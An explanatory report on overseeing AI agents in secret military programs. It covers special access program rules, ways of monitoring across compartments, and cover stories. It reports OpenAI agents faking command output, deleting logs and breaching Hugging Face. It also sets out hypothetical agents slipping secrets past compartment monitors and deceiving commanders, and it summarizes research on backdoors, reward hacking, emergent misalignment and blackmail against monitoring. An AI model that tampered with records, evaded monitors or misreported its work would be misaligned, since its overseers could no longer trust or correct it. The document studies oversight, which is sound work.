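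The two reports disagree about how far the tampering got. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 percent). In one test, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The companies may keep several kinds of log, or OpenAI may not count harmless tests, but neither report explains the difference.

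Sealing the transcripts would not have stopped this kind of tampering, because the agents changed the result before it reached the transcript. The seal would have protected the word "SPOOFTEST" just as it would have protected the real output.

A seal would have helped against agents that wanted to alter the records of what they had done. Some had already seen a flag in a forbidden way and tried to remove the evidence by deleting log files on their own machines, although they generally understood that the scorer would probably use a copy elsewhere. The investigators' transcripts came from a separate logging system, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully altering an earlier entry. Keeping a copy out of the agents' reach seems to have worked, at least until July 13, when the period under investigation ended. Agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems after that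 date.

The investigators also checked the board against the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, often where an agent's machine had reset, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

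The investigators' finding about human supervisors is less certain than these figures suggest. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search and summarize them. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's disguised code was malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. More skillful tampering would also have been harder to find.

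The agents tampered with commands and results but made little effort to alter their written reasoning, which the investigators used to establish the agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI now estimates, with hindsight, that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A military unit that stopped storing its agents' reasoning to keep fewer secrets on file would lose the kind of record that was most useful in this investigation.

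## Compartments, special access programs and who is cleared to oversee

The investigators who read the OpenAI agents' reasoning had the company's permission. In a secret military program, even a complete record of an agent's actions is useful only if someone outside the mission has permission to open it, and the armed forces, for good reasons, give few outsiders that permission.

In the US, access to classified information requires both a security clearance and a need to know. A clearance means the government trusts a person with information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Need to know means the person's job requires a particular piece of that information. An admiral with a Top Secret clearance therefore can't read every Top Secret file. A compartment enforces need to know with a list of approved people, and no one else gets access, whatever their rank.

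A special access program (SAP) has stricter rules than its classification level normally requires. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves SAPs for information that faces an exceptional threat and that ordinary measures can't protect well enough, or for cases where a statute requires one. To get access, a person must have a clearance and a need to know, pass personnel checks and be likely to contribute to the program's "execution or oversight", so overseeing a program is a recognized reason for access. But the policy also limits access to the minimum number of people necessary, so each additional overseer needs a justification.

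The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) describes a hierarchy in which broad "umbrellas" contain compartments, which may contain sub-compartments. A person with access to an umbrella normally has access to everything below it, but access to one compartment does not extend to other compartments at the same level.

### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

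The Pentagon may admit that an acknowledged program exists, but keeps its details secret. The existence of an unacknowledged program is secret. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

| Kind of program | What the public may know | Who on the defense committees may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists | All members, and one staff member per party on each committee |
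| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same people |
| Waived | Nothing | The chair, the ranking member, the staff directors and one security manager of each committee |

Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets the same reporting rules for acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. It requires a report by March 1 each year that briefly describes every program and gives its milestones, past costs and expected costs for several years ahead. A second annual report, due by February 1, justifies each new program and lists existing ones that resemble it. According to a note in the code, both requirements ended on December 31, 2021. The code does not make clear whether Congress has since restored them.

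The Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it. It must normally notify them at least 14 days before changing a program's classification, and must promptly report any change in its criteria for creating such programs.

Congress first passed the section in 1987. The Congressional Research Service (1989) described proposals to give Congress more information about the Pentagon's own special access programs. A 1990 law introduced the advance notice of classification changes and the 30-day wait for new programs. Before then, the Pentagon could report a change in a program's status up to 30 days after making it.

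To waive a report's requirements, the secretary must decide, case by case, that including certain information would harm national security. He must then give that information, with his reasons, to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such people. The 2024 rules also give access to staff directors and a security manager, so if each of the four full committees has two staff directors, about 20 people on those committees may know of a waived program. The waiver clause does not mention the 30-day wait, so the law, read literally, requires notice to the committees before even a waived program begins.

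An AI agent could enter a secret program without triggering that wait, because the Pentagon can add new capabilities to an existing program. The Department of Defense does promise to notify the defense committees when the critical information its programs protect changes. Whether replacing a human planner with an agent counts as such a change would depend on how officials described it.

Section 119 also mainly requires information about money and schedules. A committee could receive accurate reports of an agent's cost and milestones without learning that the agent had stopped keeping records at night.

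Congress can apply these rules only to programs that the Pentagon identifies. The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy* describes an earlier period when agencies used informal, unauthorized "special access" labels to hide programs within the government. Section 119a now requires separate reports on programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a form of restricted access outside the SAP system. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, the section also bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off any access the defense committees already had to classified programs when the 2022 defense authorization act became law.

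### One agent inside a secret program

The patrol boat example from the earlier sections can also illustrate who would see an agent's behavior. This time the boat carries a secret sensor that detects mines at long range, and an unacknowledged program protects the sensor. The AI agent steering the boat needs the sensor's data, so it works inside the program.

The entry rules suit people better than agents. A human recruit signs a nondisclosure agreement and may face a random polygraph test. The 2024 policy and its companion instruction don't mention AI agents, so officials would probably treat an agent as part of an information system, which an authorizing official must approve. The security baseline for these systems covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It could help catch an agent that alters a stored log, but an agent can mislead its operator without altering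 any file.

The operator and the commander see the most, at least when the boat is in contact. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can also choose to oversee testing of the program, in coordination with the offices responsible for research and purchasing. That authority covers acquisition programs, so if the agent arrives as a software update to a boat already in service, the testers may not hear of a new program to test.

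Security inspectors visit at least every two years. Their core inspection covers security management, personnel vetting, the tracking of classified material, physical security, cybersecurity and training. They are well placed to find an unlocked safe or an unregistered disk, but they may have no reason to compare the agent's mission summary with its actions.

The GAO's auditors can obtain access to a program for a specific project. Unless a law has already assigned the project to the GAO, the Pentagon first consults the leaders of the defense committees. An auditor who has never heard of a program can't easily propose a project on it.

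Members of the defense committees are allowed to see the program, but their personal staff are not, so a member who wanted to examine one night of silence would depend on the few committee staff with access.

The company that trained the model may have the least access. The Department of Defense gives industry representatives access to SAP information covered by their contract, so an engineer who knows the model's weaknesses may never observe it operating at sea. If she did find something alarming, her company could not give program material to Congress without approval from the director of the Pentagon's central SAP office. Government employees must notify that office when they brief Congress, but the policy does not explicitly require them to get the director's approval.

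Access can narrow further after a program closes. If the Pentagon archives the program, only certain special access program (SAP) offices keep access, and they may grant it to others "as necessary to inform current activities". The department's record-retention rules still apply, but an inspector who later wants access has to persuade one of those offices that the inquiry meets that standard.

An agent in such a program also needs to refuse questions from people without the right access. If an inspector asks why the boat stopped recording, "you don't have access to that" may be the correct answer, but an agent with something to hide could say the same thing. The unit can take this decision away from the agent by having separate software check the inspector's access and release the record.

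The Pentagon keeps a central database of who has access to which program. An AI agent should not be able to browse it, because it would show which overseers can see each part of the agent's work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working at the FBI, used the bureau's case system in a similar way, searching it for signs that he was under investigation.

### How a report travels, and where it stops

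Imagine that a technician finds no entries in the boat's log between 02:00 and 02:40. At one action every 30 seconds, about 80 actions are missing. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out what happens if she reports the gap as a security incident:

1. Her report goes through her organization's leadership to the program's security officer within 24 hours of the discovery.
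2. An inquiry official determines the scope of the incident. If the security officer agrees that it is a minor "infraction", the paperwork stays at the site for inspectors to review later.
3. A more serious "violation" goes to the SAP office of the military department or other component responsible. That office receives a first report within 10 business days and has seven more to decide on initial action.
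4. The final report is due within 30 business days of the notification, and the office has another 14 to announce its decision.

If the incident may have exposed special access program information, the component's office must also tell the Pentagon's central office within 48 hours. Reports of actual and potential compromises then go to the deputy secretary of defense and the under secretary for intelligence and security.

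The final decision could therefore take 44 business days, about two months, even without an extension, and the boat could sail every night in the meantime. Its commander can stop it on the first day, but only if he sees the gap as both a records problem and a reason to distrust the agent.

This process deals mainly with leaks. Investigators ask whether anyone compromised SAP information, at what classification level, and how to recover it. A forty-minute gap on a friendly boat may not involve a leak. A conscientious security officer could call the gap an infraction or a technical fault, and the report would then go no further than the site. Section 119 does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about the gap, although other laws might apply.

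The manual offers another route for insider threats, including damage through "the loss or degradation of department resources or capabilities". An officer who thought of the agent as an insider could use this route. But the penalties in the ordinary incident process apply to people, whose access the component can limit, suspend or revoke. Several boats may run copies of the same agent, so suspending it on one boat would leave the copies on the others running.

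The technician may suspect deliberate concealment and want to avoid her managers. She doesn't need their approval to report fraud, waste, abuse or corruption, but she can't use the ordinary hotline for a matter inside a SAP. The Department of Defense requires her to use a channel provided by the component's SAP security director, and the site must post the details. This makes sense for security, because her call could expose the ordinary hotline's staff to secrets they aren't cleared to hear. But it also means that her complaint starts with a channel chosen by the component that runs the program. US rules forbid officials to classify information to hide wrongdoing, but enforcing that ban requires a complaint to reach someone independent who has access.

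### What the developer knows and the military does not

A technician can find a gap in a log without being able to explain it. The explanation may lie in the model's training, which the developer knows much more about than the navy does.

CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The experiment shows that testers can miss a fault if they see only a model's answers. CNAS concludes that anyone deciding on a high-stakes deployment also needs to understand what happened during training. Because the researchers created the fault on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

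In a secret program, the developer may have only the training history and the military only the mission records. Log entries missing from the mission records might match a shortcut the model learned in an office task a year earlier, but nobody would make the connection unless one side shared what it knew.

Relations between the department and its suppliers affect how much they share. CNAS attributes the department's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 partly to disagreement over how to handle reliability and alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the objectives its operators intend. The department's AI strategy, released that January, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September, officials were preparing to switch suppliers. This may settle a disagreement over terms, but the new supplier's engineers will need their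 own access before they can investigate a fault in the field.

Since a company's access depends on its contract, the navy could include failure reports in the work it pays for and name a few engineers to receive them. It could often remove the location and the sensor's performance from a report before sharing it. The engineers could then study why the agent stopped recording without learning which shipping lane it was watching.

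### An agent that works across compartments

Suppose fleet headquarters also uses an AI agent to plan missions. The agent combines the boat's sensor with secret decoy transmitters and an ally's listening posts. A separate program protects each of the three.

Planners need to combine secret capabilities, and the 2024 policy encourages them to do so sooner. Under Department of Defense rules, information about a secret capability becomes relevant to joint planners once the capability is expected to have an operational effect within 36 months. An AI agent would be most useful to those planners when their work draws on several compartments.

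In one possible failure, the planning agent finds that the decoys would work better if their manufacturer knew the sensor's exact range. It exports the range from the sensor program as a "calibration file", then sends that file to the manufacturer with a routine update for the decoys. The sensor program's monitor sees the agent moving a calibration file to an approved planning folder, and the decoy program's monitor sees a normal update, so neither can tell that the agent has given a secret to a company with no access to the sensor program.

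Some people could legally look at both records. Each year, the deputy secretary of defense approves a list of positions whose holders have access to all of the department's special access programs. But these officials are unlikely to spend much time comparing update files. The agent can compare the files in seconds, so it may have a fuller working knowledge than officials with the same access.

The ally's listening posts create a further difficulty because US personnel need a foreign government's approval to see its SAP information, unless that government has delegated the decision to the director of the Pentagon's central SAP office. An American inspector investigating an American agent may therefore need a foreign official's consent to read part of the evidence.

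The number of combinations to watch grows faster than the number of programs. An agent with access to *n* compartments can move information between

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of them. With three compartments there are three pairs, and with seven there are 21. Seven monitors who each have access to a single compartment can inspect all seven separately, but none of the pairs.

Monitors with overlapping access can cover every pair of compartments without any one of them seeing everything. For example, with compartments numbered 1 to 7, each of seven monitors could have access to one of these sets: 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6. Every pair of compartments appears in exactly one set, so there is always a monitor who can compare the two logs. If one monitor turns out to be a spy, he has access to three compartments instead of seven.

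The arrangement is weaker against a leak that passes through three compartments. A single monitor has access to all three in only seven of the 35 possible combinations. For each of the other 28, three of the seven monitors would each have access to two of the three compartments, which might be enough for one of them to raise a question. The arrangement also triples the number of access permissions, from seven to 21, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of admitting as few people as possible.

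The Pentagon already gives some monitors partial access. Its central SAP office runs a process that lets specialists such as contract auditors and polygraph examiners see what their work requires while limiting detailed briefings. People who review agents' logs could work similarly. A reviewer can notice that a sensor's calibration file moved from one program to another and ask why, without knowing what the sensor detects.

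### What compartments keep out of an agent's reach

Compartments can protect secrets from AI agents as well as from people. The calibration leak happened because one agent had access to both programs. An agent confined to the decoy program could not have leaked the sensor's range, because it would not have had that information.

Comparing one agent that serves all seven compartments with seven agents that serve one each shows how much this helps. The comparison assumes that each agent has an independent 2 percent chance per year of a failure that exposes everything it can read.

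| Result over a year | One shared agent | Seven separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing at least one compartment | 2% | 13% |
| Average number of compartments exposed | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Average number of pairs exposed together | 0.42 | 0.0084 |
| Chance of exposing all seven | 2% | Almost zero |

Separation makes a small leak more likely because more agents can fail, but the average number of exposed compartments stays the same. The benefit is that secrets leak together less often. An enemy who learns the sensor's range can do more damage if he also knows where the decoys are, and the separate agents expose such pairs one-fiftieth as often.

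The assumption of independent failures is doubtful. If all seven agents are copies of one model, a single event could trigger the same flaw in all of them. In the worst case, where all seven fail together or not at all, the second column would match the first. Using different models would make joint failure less likely, though models trained by similar methods may have similar faults.

The agents must also be prevented from passing information to each other. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents passed information through their shared software store. Security staff would have to examine every shared service as a possible connection between compartments, including those that supervise the agents. For example, a monitoring system that can read all seven logs can carry information between compartments if an agent learns to write to it and read from it.

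The navy could still let the separate agents cooperate through a person. The sensor's agent might propose an exact range, and an officer with access to both programs could approve a less precise figure for the decoys' manufacturer. This would slow planning, and a tired officer might approve whatever appears on the screen. But someone other than the agent would have to decide on the transfer, and the approval would leave a record that both programs' monitors could read.

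## Cover stories and front organizations

An officer inside a compartment can refuse to answer questions about it, but a curious person learns from the refusal that there is something to find out. A cover story gives that person a false answer, and someone who believes it may stop asking.

If a navy patrol boat leaves its base every afternoon and returns every morning, dock workers will wonder what it does at night. The navy doesn't want them to know that the boat is watching for minelayers, so it might say that the boat is surveying the seabed.

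### What makes a cover story hold

A survey boat tows a sonar slowly along parallel lines. If a navy boat posing as a survey boat drifts in the same spot for three hours without lights, a fisherman who sees it has reason to doubt the cover story. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* uses the term "competing observable" for anything an adversary can see that contradicts a deception. Planners can hide it, work it into the story, disable the channel through which the adversary would learn of it, or accept the risk. The navy might keep the boat away from the fishing grounds, or make it known that survey boats stop to calibrate their instruments.

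A conspicuous object sometimes fits a cover story better than a hidden one. Time's *The Secret Army* describes an American team in Honduras in the early 1980s that located guerrillas in El Salvador by their radio transmissions. The team had covered the small military satellite dish outside its house with only a plastic garbage bag. An Army security unit flew in a large commercial dish so that the team could pass more convincingly as rich tourists.

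Documents help a cover story withstand scrutiny. For the survey boat, these might include a survey plan, a notice to other ships and an invoice for sonar repairs. An AI agent could write all three in a few minutes. Faking a record that somebody else keeps, such as a bank statement or an entry in the port's register, would be harder. A real business produces such records through its ordinary work. According to Time, an Army intelligence unit operated a refrigeration company in Panama as a front for its agents.

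A cover story is also more likely to be exposed when more people know the truth. If each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, the secret has about a 90 percent chance of lasting the year with ten people and about a 13 percent chance with 200. But when only ten people know, only they can tell when one of them is using the cover for his own purposes.

### When friendly units believe the story

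Most staff at a headquarters do not know about its deceptions. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, a small cell plans them in an "access-controlled, parallel planning process" rather than openly with the other planners. The cell normally consists of the command's deception officer, any appointed deception planners, and the deception officers of the command's component forces. Strict need-to-know rules apply to each deception and each part of it, so a soldier could help build a decoy without learning what it is for.

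The doctrine's warning against mistaking a deception for fact mainly concerns information that reaches the commander or the public. A supply clerk who believes a false story does little harm unless a decision relies on her figures.

An investigator judging an AI agent's false statement needs to know whether the commander approved it for that audience. Suppose the harbor office at the boat's own base asks the agent where it is going, and the agent answers that it has a seabed survey to finish. The harbor staff serve in the same navy but have no access to the program, so the commander may have ordered the agent to give them this false answer. The message alone therefore does not establish disloyalty. An approved cover story would not, however, excuse the agent for telling its commander the same thing.

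Sometimes an uncleared colleague needs part of the truth. If the survey plan gives a false location for the boat, the harbor office might send a dredger into the lane the boat will actually use. The agent should not have to choose between risking a collision and revealing the real route. The navy can give the agent a duty officer to contact, who knows the route and has the authority to move the dredger without explaining why.

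People who get no explanation may also supply their own. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025) describes Robert Salas, an Air Force captain who was at the controls of ten nuclear missiles in a Montana bunker in 1967. Guards reported a glowing oval above the front gate, and all ten missiles went out of action. His superiors ordered him never to discuss it.

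Pentagon investigators concluded decades later that the Air Force had been testing a device that imitated the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the tests secret because the Soviet Union could have learned from them that a first strike might disable American missiles. Salas, the officer at the controls, believes that extraterrestrials intervened to prevent a nuclear war. If the investigators are right, he could not have accurately reported what had happened to his missiles, however honest he was.

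### Yellow Fruit

After the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980, the US Army built up a group of secret units for intelligence and special operations. Their missions cost more than $150 million between 1981 and 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). One of the units, code-named Yellow Fruit, was assigned to make sure the others kept their secrets. Yellow Fruit delivered the large satellite dish to Honduras.

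Colonel James Longhofer, who ran the Army's special operations office, created Yellow Fruit with his aides. In a 1988 magazine excerpt from his book on secret military units, the journalist Steven Emerson writes that Yellow Fruit operated under commercial cover outside the Pentagon and grew to a staff of nine. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, ran it from Annandale, Virginia, as a private security company called Business Security International. This cover made sense because neighbors would expect such a company to own surveillance equipment and employ former soldiers.

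The company also had to look successful. Emerson writes that keeping up the cover became "a license to spend money extravagantly". An auditor reviewing an ordinary Army office can question a bill for an expensive dinner. At Business Security International, the unit might have answered that a prosperous company takes its clients to dinner. The auditor could have rejected that answer only if someone outside the unit had decided in advance how prosperous the company needed to look.

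The Army advanced Duncan money and checked his expenses afterward. He had to account for about $157,000 in advances, according to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Dale E. Duncan* (1987), and each voucher he submitted reduced the amount he still had to explain. The main evidence of how the money was spent therefore came from the people who spent it.

A military judge thought the Army had arranged its secret finances this way on purpose. In 1985, Colonel James Noble acquitted Master Sergeant Ramon Barron, who had worked for Duncan, of charges over money from a covert operation. *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money* (Gerth, 1987) quotes Noble as saying that the Army had acted "to cut off the ability to find the money". This also makes it harder for investigators to prove theft later.

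### How the affair came to light

In 1983, two of the unit's officers complained that Duncan was using phony receipts to cover nearly $90,000 in missing funds, Time reported. The new head of special operations asked Longhofer to investigate. Longhofer had moved to another post by then, but he had created the unit. He initially concluded that the accusers could not prove their charges.

The complaint might have ended there if Colonel Jerry King, who commanded a rival secret unit, had not sent the two men to more senior officials. He later boasted to associates that he had blown the whistle on his old rivals. The accusation therefore reached senior officials partly because of a feud, which an organization cannot plan to have.

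The Army audited the company's accounts in mid-1983. In the administrative investigation that followed, the investigating officer found evidence of substantial financial irregularities by many people in the operation, according to the U.S. Army Court of Military Review's *United States v. Duncan*. In December the Army disbanded Yellow Fruit, about a year after organizing it, and referred the case to the Department of Justice.

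More than three years later, the Pentagon said it had just learned of a Swiss bank account that the unit had set up without authorization. CBS News reported that someone had withdrawn $2.5 million from the account in a single day in 1985 and used $75,000 of it to charter a ship carrying weapons to Nicaragua's contra rebels. Congress had already made such military aid illegal. A Pentagon official told Gerth that William Golden, who had first questioned Duncan's expenses, now said he was one of the account's signatories. Golden had not told officials about the account until very recently.

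The Swiss account is the weakest part of the story. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *Story of a Pentagon Secret Swiss Account Unverified* (1987) reported that investigators could not substantiate its link to the contra shipment. One source said there was no evidence the account existed, and another said the witness had withdrawn some of his claims. The official Gerth cited had separately acknowledged that, after a two-year investigation, the Army still could not account for all of the unit's money. The unit's financial records were too poor for officials to confirm the allegation or quickly rule it out.

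### What the courts decided

A federal jury convicted Duncan in February 1986 on three counts, all of which the appeals court overturned fourteen months later. The civilian case had turned on three of his vouchers:

| Voucher | What the government alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $8,400 to charter an airplane | He had paid only $400 of it from the advance | The jury acquitted him |
| $56,230 for electronic equipment | Another Army agency had paid | The trial judge dismissed the counts |
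| $796 for an airline ticket | He had paid nothing, because he used a frequent-flyer certificate | The jury convicted him, but the appeals court reversed |

The jury asked whether a free ticket belonged to the government or to the traveler who had earned it. The trial judge answered that ownership did not matter. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed, because Duncan had at least an arguable right to claim the ticket's value if it was his. The government conceded that his theft conviction should be overturned too.

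The Army tried Duncan separately, starting in October 1986. The court-martial convicted him of larceny, forgery, conspiracy to obstruct justice and other offenses, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The officer who reviewed the sentence reduced it to seven.

In 1992, the U.S. Army Court of Military Review ruled that the original charges and the first additional set had to be dismissed because the Army had taken too long. The rules allowed 120 days, and the court counted 481 for the original charges. Military prosecutors had waited for their civilian colleagues to finish, partly because they believed the Justice Department could order them to. The court held that the department had no such power. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals, a higher court, ruled on the case in 1993.

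The Army also court-martialed Longhofer on charges of disobeying an order to stay out of his old group's affairs and failing to investigate Duncan thoroughly. By May 1987 he was out of prison and appealing.

One appeal ruling was based on who owned a free ticket and the other on delay, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone stole. Neither declared that the money had been properly spent. The case history is better evidence about controls, because Yellow Fruit's cover kept ordinary financial staff away and the first senior officer to hear the complaint passed it to the unit's founder.

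### A law for commercial cover

Congress later wrote rules for front companies into sections 431 to 437 of Title 10 of the US Code. These rules let the secretary of defense authorize commercial activities that provide security for intelligence collection abroad, and require that the activities be approved, audited and reported to Congress. A secret company can therefore be lawful if someone outside it has approved it and someone audits its finances.

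Such rules would have addressed much of what went wrong at Business Security International, but as written they might not have applied to it. Yellow Fruit mainly protected the secrecy of other units, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as security for intelligence collection.

AI agents would strain the approval step first. An agent with permission to maintain a cover story might register a web domain, open a shop on it and start taking payments in an afternoon. Its commander may see this as a detail of the existing story, although the agent has in effect started a business. A unit can avoid this confusion by deciding beforehand which steps, such as opening a bank account or signing a contract, count as starting a company that needs its own approval.

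Financial audits can also miss deception that doesn't involve money. Suppose the survey boat's agent runs a small front company that sells seabed maps. The company takes in $3,000 a month, spends $2,800 and keeps a receipt for everything. An auditor would find the books in order even if the agent had used the company's email account to send false assurances to its own supervisors. Someone would have to read the emails to discover the deception.

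### Yankee Blue

Yellow Fruit lasted about a year. The Wall Street Journal described another false story that apparently circulated inside the Air Force for decades, until nobody could be sure who believed it.

As part of their induction, some new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programs received a briefing on a fake program called Yankee Blue. Their briefers gave them a photograph of what looked like a flying saucer and described it as an antigravity vehicle that the program was trying to reverse-engineer. They told the officers never to mention it again, and many never learned that the program was fake.

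Sean Kirkpatrick, a government scientist, uncovered the practice while leading a Pentagon office that Congress had ordered to investigate reports of unidentified objects. One former officer was visibly terrified when he spoke to Kirkpatrick's team, because he had been warned that revealing the secret could lead to prison or execution. Other men had not even told their wives. An official told the director of national intelligence in a briefing that the practice had affected "hundreds and hundreds of people" who had signed nondisclosure agreements.

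According to the newspaper, the defense secretary's office ordered the Air Force in the spring of 2023 to stop the briefings. Investigators had not established why officers started them. They may have been a hazing ritual, a test of loyalty or a deliberate deception, so Yankee Blue may not have begun as a cover story.

Sue Gough, a Pentagon spokeswoman, acknowledged that Kirkpatrick's office had found fake classified program materials about extraterrestrials, but public records do not confirm the details of the report. The Black Vault's *Pentagon Denies Existence of “Yankee Blue” Memo Reported by Wall Street Journal* describes a September 2025 response to a records request, in which the defense secretary's office said it had no record of the 2023 order. The site, which collects released government documents, also reports that the Air Force's investigators found no records of the ritual. A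 failed records search is weak evidence that nothing happened, particularly if people handed the material over in person and told the recipients to keep quiet. But without such records, the evidence for the scale of the practice and the wording of the order to stop it comes mainly from the newspaper's interviews and documents.

The secrecy rules made the false story hard to correct. An officer who had doubts believed it would be a crime to ask a colleague about Yankee Blue. Anyone who wanted to tell the victims the truth would have needed a list of them, and there is no sign that the briefers kept one.

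The newspaper found a related episode from the 1980s with a clearer military purpose. An Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada where the Air Force was developing stealth aircraft. The Air Force worried that local people might see one, and the F-117 stealth fighter looked strange enough at the time to make the flying saucer story plausible. In 2023, long after the aircraft had ceased to be secret, the retired colonel told Pentagon investigators that the photographs were fake.

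False stories of this kind eventually took up overseers' time. Former Pentagon officials publicly alleged that the government was hiding alien technology, which led to Kirkpatrick's investigation. His office had to search some of the country's most secret programs to find out whether the government had fooled its own people.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), an earlier edition of the joint doctrine, the successful end of a deception should avoid revealing it to the adversary. Planners who follow that advice have a reason not to correct people on their own side who believed the story, because each correction could leak the secret.

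An AI agent could leave behind false information that lasts even longer. To support its cover, the survey boat might send invented depth readings to the navy's chart office. Those readings could remain in the database after the program has ended and everyone who knew about it has changed jobs. Five years later, another agent might use them to route a ship through water that is ten meters shallower than the chart shows. The unit could avoid this by collecting real depth readings, which would also make the cover stronger. If it has to invent some, it needs a protected list of everywhere it put them, and a named office has to correct or withdraw them when the mission ends.

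### An agent's account of itself

The patrol boat's agent has to give the harbor office a plausible survey report, with times, positions, fuel use and perhaps a minor fault it repaired. It also sends the commander a report that is supposed to be true. But it writes both with the same skills, and much of the detail that makes the cover report convincing could also make a false report to the commander convincing.

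A clear and consistent report is weak evidence that an agent behaved well. Suppose that an agent misuses its freedom on 2 percent of missions. It always sends a clear and consistent report when it has behaved well, and it manages to send one 95 percent of the time when it hasn't. After reading such a report, the commander should lower his estimate of the chance of misuse only from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

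A record that the agent does not control can change the estimate much more. Suppose the base measures the fuel needed to refill the boat. The amount fails to match the reported route after 5 percent of nights without misuse, because of currents and faulty gauges, and after 60 percent of nights with misuse.

| What the commander learns | Chance after an honest mission | Chance after misuse | Revised estimate of misuse |
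|---|---|---|---|
| The report is clear and consistent | 100% | 95% | 1.9% |
| The fuel matches the report | 95% | 40% | 0.9% |
| The fuel does not match the report | 5% | 60% | 20% |

All the figures are invented, and each row starts again from 2 percent. Even after a mismatch, there is an 80 percent chance that the agent did nothing wrong, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not establish guilt.

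Genuine documents can also fail to prove the point in dispute. Duncan supported his $796 claim with an airline's statement of the flights he had taken and a copy of his wife's ticket. The statement could show that he had flown, but the dispute was about whether he had paid. An agent's supporting files might likewise prove that it visited every point on its route without showing what messages it sent on the way.

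The cover story can also corrupt the outside records a commander uses to check on the agent. A seabed survey burns less fuel than a patrol, so a unit disguising a patrol as a survey may want the base's fuel records to show a lower figure in case a spy reads them. If the agent has permission to adjust those records, the commander loses one of his few independent checks, even though the adjustment is a legitimate part of the mission.

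The unit can keep the check by leaving at least one record out of the cover. The fuel clerk, for example, could go on writing down what the pump delivered, in a ledger that stays in a locked office, out of the agent's reach. She believes the boat surveys the seabed, and nobody needs to tell her otherwise. Her figures are useful to the commander because she has no part in the cover story and no reason to make them fit it.

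## Whether agents given concealment tools would use them against their supervisors

A commander needs to check the boat's AI agent against the fuel clerk's ledger only if the agent might mislead him. That risk depends on the agent's disposition as well as its tools.

AI companies generally train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that security work can conflict with all three, because an agent may have to withhold information from a user without the right clearance, deceive an enemy or support the use of force.

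An experiment that CNAS describes shows how deception could spread by accident beyond the settings where it is allowed. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway. Similarly, an agent trained on missions in which every outsider is an enemy might learn to mislead anyone outside its unit, including an inspector general.

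CNAS suspects that military settings make misconduct more likely, because war produces situations unlike those in training and models learn from fiction in which military AIs turn on their operators. Most of the evidence comes from civilian experiments, because there is little research on military settings.

### How misconduct spreads from a narrow task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a finished model further on programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since a retrained model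 may answer one question badly and the next one normally.

The original team found no such spread when the users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for educational purposes.

Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025, this time from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for succeeding at a task. The company used programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating, for example by making the test program exit before it checked anything. Models that learned to cheat this way, which is called reward hacking, also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

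Anthropic then repeated the training but told the models that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models still cheated on the tasks, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. CNAS explains that these models did not learn to see cheating as wrong, so they did not learn to misbehave in general. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by one of the technique's developers, describes it as recasting a bad action as a benign one during training.

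Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. They measured several kinds of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. Five models trained without permission to cheat had combined misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

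### Why permission cuts both ways

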